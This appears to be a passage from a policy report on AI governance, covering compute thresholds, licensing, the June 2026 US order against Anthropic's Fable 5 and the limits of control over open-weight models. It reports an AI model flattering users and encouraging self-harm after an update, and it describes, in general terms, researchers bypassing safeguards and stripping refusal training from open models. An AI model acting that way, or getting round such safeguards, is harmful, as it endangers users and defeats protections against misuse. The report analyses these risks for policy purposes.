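Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks the present course will probably lead to human extinction, developed the idea further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argued for an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They would use it to halt that development, possibly for decades. In their judgement, the risks of loss of control, misuse and war would be low under this plan, while the risks of loss of control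 and misuse would be high if governments continued with light regulation. They acknowledged that the plan would be difficult to implement.

The institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the compute the ban would allow. The 760 H100s allowed under the US remote-access rule could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 51 days at 30% utilisation. A cap this low would therefore require inspectors to monitor clusters much smaller than those they can find in satellite photographs. The draft also restricts some AI research, since better training methods would otherwise let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

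Recent proposals with more political support are much less restrictive than this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that the head of Anthropic wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described an initiative by Finland and Norway, with twenty other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs it, but the US government opposes international regulation. Such a body could make a later cap easier to verify, but monitoring alone would not limit training.

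The best argument for licences is that they apply while the developer still controls the model. A licence could require adequate security before there is a model to steal, whereas a disclosure law lets officials punish a company only after it has broken its promises. Licensing would also affect few companies. Only twelve developers had public models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and a run at 10²⁶ cost around $100 million by one estimate, so students and small firms would not need to apply.

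Critics worry that licences would protect the companies that already have them. Large developers can pay for lawyers and safety teams, and they would probably help to write the rules. OpenAI would have been among the first applicants for the licence that Altman proposed. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute to regulate AI, also warn that some ways of doing so could centralise control over an increasingly important technology. A high threshold reduces the burden on small firms but does little for a well-funded newcomer trying to compete with the leaders.

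The other serious objection is that developers apply for a licence before there is a model to test, so the regulator has only a plan and an estimate of compute. From these it can judge whether the company has good security and a credible testing schedule, but it can't reliably tell which training runs would produce a dangerous model. Licences therefore make more sense as a check on how developers work than as a way to predict which models are dangerous. A treaty that caps compute requires no prediction about each model, but it also bans large models that would have been harmless.

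### Why thresholds miss capable models

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, made the most detailed case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. Part of her evidence came from a public leaderboard of open models. Over about two years, the average of the best daily scores for models with at most 13 billion weights rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many weights.

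Better data, fine-tuning and training on the outputs of stronger models account for much of this improvement. The leaderboard probably exaggerates it, because some models seemed to have seen the test questions in training, which is partly why Hugging Face replaced the tests in 2024. But the general trend is clear, and later small models have continued it.

Hooker also pointed out that compute does not measure harm. Two models trained with equal compute receive the same treatment even if one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and the other has not. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number. One protein model had already exceeded the biological threshold in Biden's order sixfold without appearing to be more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also escape that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of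 its training data.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accepted the purpose of thresholds but identified four ways around them:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training it and call the extra work fine-tuning. Biden's order did not say whether this counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only for models that had already crossed the threshold.
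- **Model reuse.** A new model can learn from an existing one and need much less training. Distillation is the best-known method.
- **Model expansion.** A developer can enlarge a trained model and continue from there, which saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute.
- **Extra compute at the point of use.** A model can make up for less training by working longer on each question. Thresholds ignore this compute, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also considers a major problem for them.

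Closing each gap takes a lot of judgement, as their proposed fixes show. Counting all fine-tuning would be pointless, because it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and tens of thousands of people do it. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. Published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, imply that a 2% reduction in a model's prediction error takes about 14.4% more compute. They rounded this up and suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

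The newer rules have closed some of these gaps. California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. The EU also counts fine-tuning before release, and its guidelines include the compute used to train existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. A separate EU rule covers those who modify another developer's model. Neither SB 53 nor the EU law counts the compute used to answer customers' questions.

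Algorithmic progress is harder to deal with because it weakens a compute threshold even when no developer is trying to evade it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in text prediction halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the eight-month rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. The estimate applies to developers using the best available methods, and text prediction is only a rough measure of a model's abilities. Still, a threshold that separated dangerous models from safe ones in 2023 would probably no longer do so.

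### Distillation and the allegations of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends a capable "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. These can include worked solutions, from which the student learns more per token than from ordinary internet text. The student's developer doesn't have to repeat the teacher's training, but usually starts with a model that has already been trained extensively.

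How much compute distillation saves depends on the comparison. In one set of experiments cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Other student models used a tenth of their teachers' compute or less, but a smaller model does not necessarily match its teacher on everything. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested allowing for a saving of up to about ten times, which would mean treating a distilled model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP like an ordinary one trained with 10²⁵.

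The EU did not adopt that adjustment. Its guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A company could therefore train a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distil it into a student that stays under the threshold. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick doubts that this would be a safe strategy, because the Commission can classify a model based on tests as well as compute. Regulators would also already know about the developer because of the teacher.

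Training-compute thresholds might not cover a developer that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting the outputs of its Claude models to improve their own. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month.

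If the average reply was 2,000 tokens long, the whole collection would have contained 32 billion tokens, about a five-hundredth of the text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 once on those tokens would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. The developers' compute figures would therefore barely reflect anything the student models gained.

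The number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the Chinese models gained. Anthropic competes with these companies and so has an interest in accusing them. The three developers also train large models of their own, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a very small supplement to trillions of tokens of other data. The episode shows that a developer can use distillation to supplement its own compute, but not that distillation can replace it.

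### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms but still consider thresholds useful. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider can check it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but a regulator can't run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore want tests to supplement compute thresholds rather than replace them.

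They also respond to Hooker's leaderboard, on which small models beat larger ones that were mostly older or badly trained. That result shows that compute alone does not make a model good, but a filter for frontier models requires only that the most capable models at any given time are usually among those that used the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument about language models. The argument does not hold for specialised biological models, which need rules of their own.

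How rough a compute threshold can be depends on what it triggers. If it only leads to a phone call from an official, mistakes do little harm. Hyperdimensional's critical essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepted Biden's threshold as a way to get the leading companies to talk to the government, but considered thresholds unsuitable for laws that impose substantial costs on developers. The EU's duties burden developers more than a conversation does, and a licence that officials could refuse would be a greater burden still.

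The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU threshold, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so.

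Hooker instead proposes a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examined a similar option, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A small agency could manage that number. However, a moving threshold would end scrutiny of older models as newer ones got bigger, even though the older models were no less dangerous than before.

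Heim and Koessler recommend more work on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in training methods. A threshold set in effective compute would fall in raw FLOP as methods improved, the opposite of what France and Germany wanted. It would track dangerous abilities better, but regulators would have to watch more developers each year and know how efficient each company's secret training methods were.

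## Why control falls away once weights are published

Chip controls, compute thresholds and licences all act on a model before its developer releases it. After release, a government's options depend mostly on whether the developer still holds the only copies of the weights. In June 2026 the US government forced an American company to shut down two hosted models within hours. Four days later a Chinese company published the weights of another model, which no government could shut down in the same way.

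### Two releases in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and Mythos has fewer. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, effective at once and without the usual rulemaking process.

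The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, while its other models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

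The Chinese company Z.ai made its new model, GLM-5.2, available to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June. On 16 June it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, counted nine providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter the next day.

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at the time, but it was weaker than Fable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives it a rating of 1,266 on a test of business documents, against Fable's 1,587. On the usual reading of such ratings, judges would prefer Fable's work about 86% of the time. The two releases therefore allow a fair comparison of how much control each developer kept, but the models were not equally dangerous.

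### What the order was about

The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government considered this serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

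Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested other models on the one exploit in the Amazon report, and all of them reproduced it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese lab known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The Commerce Department never published its letter or its evidence, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted shortly after the order, so outsiders could not judge who was right. If Anthropic was right about Kimi, though, attackers could still get everything the order denied them from a model outside American control.

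The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, including giving the government earlier access to new models and quickly reporting serious bypasses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, nineteen days after losing it.

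### Doubts about the legal basis

Mayer Brown's lawyers found two legal grounds in the letter, both of which raised problems. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence where goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

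Export law covers "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The letter did not name the item. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it did not already have that power. The regulation about military intelligence applies to particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners anywhere. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the order within weeks, which left little time for a court to settle these questions.

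Rozenshtein notes that model weights would fit export law much better than access does, since the weights are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would miss ordinary users and mainly affect foreign employees who work with the files. A ban on foreign nationals would shut out fewer engineers than Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) suggest in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that it shuts most of the leading labs' engineers out of their best models, citing a foreign-born share of up to 70% among technical staff, but many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign. Losing the others would still have been serious for a company trying to repair the model in question.

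Nobody doubted that the order would work. Anthropic also sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but one letter to Anthropic was enough to stop Fable everywhere.

If Z.ai had received the same letter about GLM-5.2 on 17 June, it could have closed its own service and deleted the files it had posted, but it could not have stopped the nine other providers or anyone who had already downloaded the weights. The Commerce Department has no authority over a company in China, but even an order from the Chinese government would have come too late. The US government could have put pressure on American hosts and repositories. Such rules have some effect, but they don't reach a computer in a private office in São Paulo. Nobody could have limited the order to foreigners either, because there is no list of who holds a copy.

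### What a host can do and a publisher can't

A developer that keeps its weights can refuse users access. Anthropic could not do this by nationality at short notice, so its only quick response was to cut off everyone. With more preparation, a host can be selective. The exemption of 26 June reopened Mythos to approved organisations only. On the same day, another American developer released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. A developer that publishes its weights can ask people to register before downloading them, but the first person to do so can pass the file on to anyone.

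A host also sees what people do with the model. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly so that its staff can study attempts to defeat the safeguards. The publisher of an open-weight model may learn little more than how often people download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That number does not show who the users are or how many there are, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Researchers are working on watermarks that would at least identify which model produced a text, but many of these depend on software that the user can switch off.

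Third, a publisher gives up the ability to correct mistakes. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user, and the users didn't have to do anything. If OpenAI had found the same fault in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it could have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch. Some users would never have heard of the correction, and anyone who liked the fault could have kept the faulty version.

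Many of the most useful safeguards run outside the model. Fable's include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass through Anthropic's servers and block the dangerous ones. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, which annoys programmers. But a host can adjust its classifiers later. Anthropic says it rewrote Fable's biology classifier over several weeks to let through more legitimate questions.

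A publisher can include a classifier in the download, but Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" for users to disable, since users decide which programs run on their own machines. The tools are still useful to an honest business that wants to keep its product safe.

Finally, a host can withdraw the model altogether and later restore it, so a mistaken shutdown is much less harmful than a mistaken publication. If the US government was wrong about Fable, Fable's customers lost nineteen days of service, whereas nobody can recall the weights of GLM-5.2 if Z.ai was wrong to publish them.

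Publishing the weights does not remove all these powers at once. Someone who uses a published model through a cloud host is still subject to whatever controls that host applies.

| Power | Only the developer hosts the model | Another company hosts the published model | The user runs the published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a user | The developer | That host, but the user can go to another | Nobody |
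| See how people use the model | The developer | That host, if it keeps records | Only the user |
| Correct a fault | The developer, for everyone at once | That host, for its own customers | Only the user |
| Filter requests and answers | The developer | That host, if it wants to | The user, who can also remove the filters |
| Withdraw the model | The developer | That host, from its own service | Only the user |

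For many customers, the publisher's lack of control is an advantage. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits, technical access without borders", according to Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order against Anthropic showed foreign governments and companies that depending on American models is risky, and so pushed them towards Chinese open-weight models. They point to a Japanese lab that promoted its new model as free of export-control risk, and to the American defence contractor Palantir, which advised customers to use open-weight models.

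The argument is plausible, but the timing is weaker evidence for it than claimed. GLM-5.2 has been described as a response to the order, but a model of that size takes too long to train for that to be true. At most, Z.ai hurried the release or changed the advertising. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining share on OpenRouter since late 2024, well before anyone had reason to fear such an order. The nineteen days without Fable probably reduced trust in American providers somewhat, but nobody has yet measured how many customers they lost.

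### How quickly the weights spread

Copying a model is easy because its weights are just a large file. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which Z.ai stores at two bytes each, so the file is about 1.51 terabytes. That fits on a single 2-terabyte drive. A byte is eight bits, and a fast office connection carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second:

(1.51 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,080 seconds

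Downloading 1.5 terabytes of weights takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes at 1 gigabit a second, about a day and a half at a home speed of 100 megabits a second, and 20 minutes between data centres with a 10-gigabit link. A version stored at one byte per weight is half the size, so it takes half as long.

Copying a model is far easier than training one. The file for Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes, so it takes less than two hours to copy at 1 gigabit a second. The training run would have taken a single H100 about 1,200 years, even at its theoretical peak speed throughout.

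Each copy is as good as the original and can be the source of others. Suppose that everyone who has the GLM-5.2 file passes it to one new person every 3 hours and 20 minutes. The number of copies doubles each time, so one copy becomes 128 after a day, more than 16,000 after two days and about two million after three, which is how long the US government took to act against Fable. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because most people who download the file won't pass it on, though a repository can serve thousands of people at once. According to GitHub's *GLM 5*, Z.ai offered the weights on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese repository, so even complete cooperation from Hugging Face, the American site, would have left another source open.

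A licence does not slow this down. *Beyond the Binary* describes allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence expressly prohibited it. GLM-5.2's MIT licence doesn't prohibit any use and has no clause letting Z.ai withdraw permission.

### Whether built-in safeguards survive

Because external filters are easy to remove, the safety of a published model depends on what its developer has trained into the weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training comes at the end of a long process and mostly teaches the model when to withhold information it has already learned.

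In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested models from which people had removed this training. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's article as it appeared in The Irish Times, reported that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse. The journalists also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 themselves, in less than ten minutes and without special hardware.

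The developer of one free program for this purpose told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and download counts include repeat downloads and copies that are never used. Google responded that the problem affects all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it would not publish a model it judged to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it had found sufficient ways to reduce that risk.

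The tests showed that altered models will answer, but not that the answers would be much use to an attacker, which depends on how much the model knows. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 were far behind the best models of 2026, so their refusals provided little protection. The risk increases as published models improve. Altering Gemma 4 took 90 minutes, which suggests that newer models from the same developer are no harder to alter.

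In August 2026, University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that researchers there and at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo lab, said the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, according to University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Users do also find ways past the safeguards of hosted models, but Anthropic responded to the Amazon report within three weeks by changing what Fable would do for everyone. Nobody can make such a change for everyone who uses the 21 open-weight models.

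Removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but in recent months it has become much easier and more popular, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Casper and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without meaning to.

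Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Law enforcement can pursue the people who make the images, but developers cannot switch off the generators.

### Safeguards that are meant to last

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that people can't easily undo. One family of methods trains a finished model further so that it loses dangerous knowledge or can't use it. Developers of these methods often report that their models resist thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues examined other researchers' attacks on the same models and concluded that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

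A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help somebody make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. One model learned from ordinary data, and the others from filtered data.

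The full version of the filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms and kept those with fewer than two matches, more than 91% of the collection. A small language model then read the remaining documents and judged which were about dangerous biology. This second stage took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the list had caught, about 8% of the main collection, and the resulting models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

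To test whether an attacker could restore the removed knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned their own models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats. They resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other methods but did not affect the filtered models.

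That is a real improvement, but an attacker could train the model for much longer than the researchers did. Their attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s. A few thousand more steps would cost very little. O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable text may be harder to get than compute. The test they used contains only fairly harmless material, yet its questions and documents cost more than $200,000. Really dangerous material would probably cost even more to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

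The filtered models also answered the questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could read them too, so the model may not add much. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search better than beginners, and a model with expert knowledge might likewise find and combine more than one without it. A second safeguard, which interferes with the model's use of dangerous passages, helped, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

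It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the largest models. GLM-5.2 has more than a hundred times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and larger models may infer more from the little that a filter misses. OpenAI filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found the filtering ineffective.

Filtering seems to work best for a large field of technical knowledge. It works less well for narrow scientific topics or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is particularly awkward because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, and a model that had never read about software vulnerabilities would be poor at helping programmers. The best lasting safeguard so far therefore suits biology but does little against hacking, which was the ability that worried the US government about Fable and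 led to the June order.

Other researchers want to release a model while keeping some control over it. A developer could publish most of the weights and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that every user would still need its cooperation. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can often reconstruct small missing parts, and that constant traffic between the published and withheld layers slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they work only with its help, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.2 has over ten thousand times as many. Tying a model to special secure chips would exclude people who don't own them. Each method leaves the developer partly hosting the model, so it postpones publication without making it safe.

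### The EU's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act has explicitly allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to limit the supply of a released model, withdraw it or recall it. Commission officials say they would try talks with the developer first, and may use measures including recall if talks aren't enough. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during formal talks, the Commission can make the offer binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures.

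Developers of open models are exempt from some transparency duties, but under the European Commission's *Recital 104* an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model that poses a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore request a recall of GLM-5.2 if it classified the model as a systemic risk.

What the developer would then have to do is much less clear. The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models inside them. *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, and withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent its supply on the market.

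If lawyers applied these definitions to models, Anthropic could carry out either measure in an afternoon. Z.ai could partly withdraw a model by deleting its files from the repositories, closing its own service to Europeans and asking other hosts to do the same. It could not usefully recall one, because users who returned a file would still have their copy, and Z.ai cannot disable copies remotely. The word "aiming" may matter, because on one reading a developer would satisfy the law by making a serious attempt, even if it failed. The Act does not settle this question for models.

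Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, states that after an open-source release the necessary measures "may be more difficult to implement". It gives this as a reason for developers to tell the EU's AI Office early about models they plan to publish. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the voluntary code of practice similarly encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings before release, because they can hardly monitor a published model.

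A recall request would still lead careful European businesses to stop using the model, and the Commission could fine a developer that refused to cooperate. A company that earns a lot in Europe would take that possibility seriously when deciding whether to publish. The threat would matter much less to a developer with no European business. In either case, the EU has most of its influence before the weights are published, when it can still affect that decision.

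### Leaked and stolen weights

A developer can also lose these powers through a leak. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued to share and modify the model. Meta published the next version openly that July.

A thief who steals a hosted model's weights gets only the weights, unless they also break into the surrounding systems. The classifiers Anthropic uses with Fable would stay behind, as would the user records and the ability to block users. The stolen weights would include any refusal training, but the tests of open-weight models give little reason to expect it to last.

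An ordinary user would have more trouble getting a stolen model than a published one. Reputable repositories and cloud companies would refuse to distribute a model they knew to be stolen, because its owner could sue them, whereas nine companies could legally sell the published model GLM-5.2 at once. But the most worrying thieves, such as a government stealing a model for its intelligence service, would use it secretly on their own machines, and the developer might not find out for months.

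A large weights file is harder to steal because the developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that store it. At 10 megabits a second, a file as large as GLM-5.2's would take 14 days to get out, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice. Once a thief has a complete copy, it can be moved as easily as any other file.

Governments can require such precautions. The EU already requires developers to protect systemic-risk models from theft, and US prosecutors can charge thieves. But the US government eliminated its export category for model weights when it abolished the Diffusion Rule. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than any other part of a model, yet in June 2026 the government used that law against people who would never have received the weights.

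## Requiring permission to publish weights

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Such a rule would apply at the last point when a government can prevent the weights from spreading by stopping one company, because only the developer has copies until it publishes them. Several US bills drafted in 2026 would let officials block the release of a dangerous model, which could include publishing its weights.

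### Which models, which tests and who decides

A permission rule could not cover all the millions of models on Hugging Face, many of them slightly altered copies of others, so officials would need a quick way to decide which ones deserve attention. A filter based on training compute alone would miss efficient models and specialised biological ones. A better filter would also catch any model that does about as well as the best published ones on standard tests of hacking or biology. Citing an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the question is how close a model is to the frontier on dangerous abilities, not simply whether its weights are open.

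A regulator can reasonably test a hosted model with its safeguards on, because the provider controls them. Other people can modify a published model, so the regulator has to test what it could do after those changes. The tester would remove the refusal training, fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject, connect it to a search engine and other tools, and let it work for a long time on each question.

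OpenAI did much of this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 and was at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models already available. A permission rule would replace this arrangement, in which the company designed the test, ran it and decided whether to publish.

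Even thorough testing gives only a lower limit on what a model could do if misused, because an attacker could spend longer on it and use tools that did not exist at the time of testing. A sensible regulator would therefore refuse permission to publish the weights of a model that came close to the danger threshold in testing, as well as one that crossed it.

A permission rule also has to specify who decides. The developer knows the model best but gains most from releasing it. Government evaluators may have access to classified information about weapons that outside auditors usually lack. It is just as important to specify what happens if nobody decides in time. If the developer must wait for approval, a delay keeps the weights private, but if officials must object before a deadline and miss it, the developer can publish the weights, which can't be undone.

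The last choice is the standard. Testing is worth the delay when

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that publishing the model leads to a serious harm, d is the chance that the tests would reveal the danger, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the delay. If p is 1% and d is 50%, the harm must be more than 200 times as large as the cost of waiting. A hosted model usually has a smaller H, since its provider can withdraw it when trouble starts, so the same level of ability can justify a stricter rule for published weights. Nobody can measure p or H well, and most of the disagreement about open weights is really about those two quantities.

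### What export law leaves out

US export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has made public without limits on passing it on. The exclusion makes sense for textbooks and conference papers, which foreigners can read anyway. Its effect on model weights is odd, because a developer can avoid the controls by publishing the weights that the controls are meant to protect.

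The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a category called 4E091 for model weights. As the law firm King & Spalding explained in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule required a licence worldwide for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded published weights, so an American company would have needed a licence to send an unpublished model to a firm in Brazil, but not to post the same file for anyone to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, takes its title from this difference.

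Officials made the exclusion because they judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* adds the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. The exclusion also had little effect in 2025, since Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, had used less than two fifths of the compute at which the control began.

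In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He contrasted this with the previous year, when policymakers "were debating a ban on open weight models".

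The exclusion comes from a regulation, so the Commerce Department could make an exception for weights, as it did for strong encryption software in the 1990s. The department treated posting that software on the internet as an export, even though posting something usually means publishing it. Those rules led to the lawsuits that now shape the argument about weights and free speech.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the June directive to Anthropic and argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Existing law offers two obvious ones. Before publication, the weights are unpublished technology, so the government can restrict who receives them. It can also restrict the chips a developer needs for its next model.

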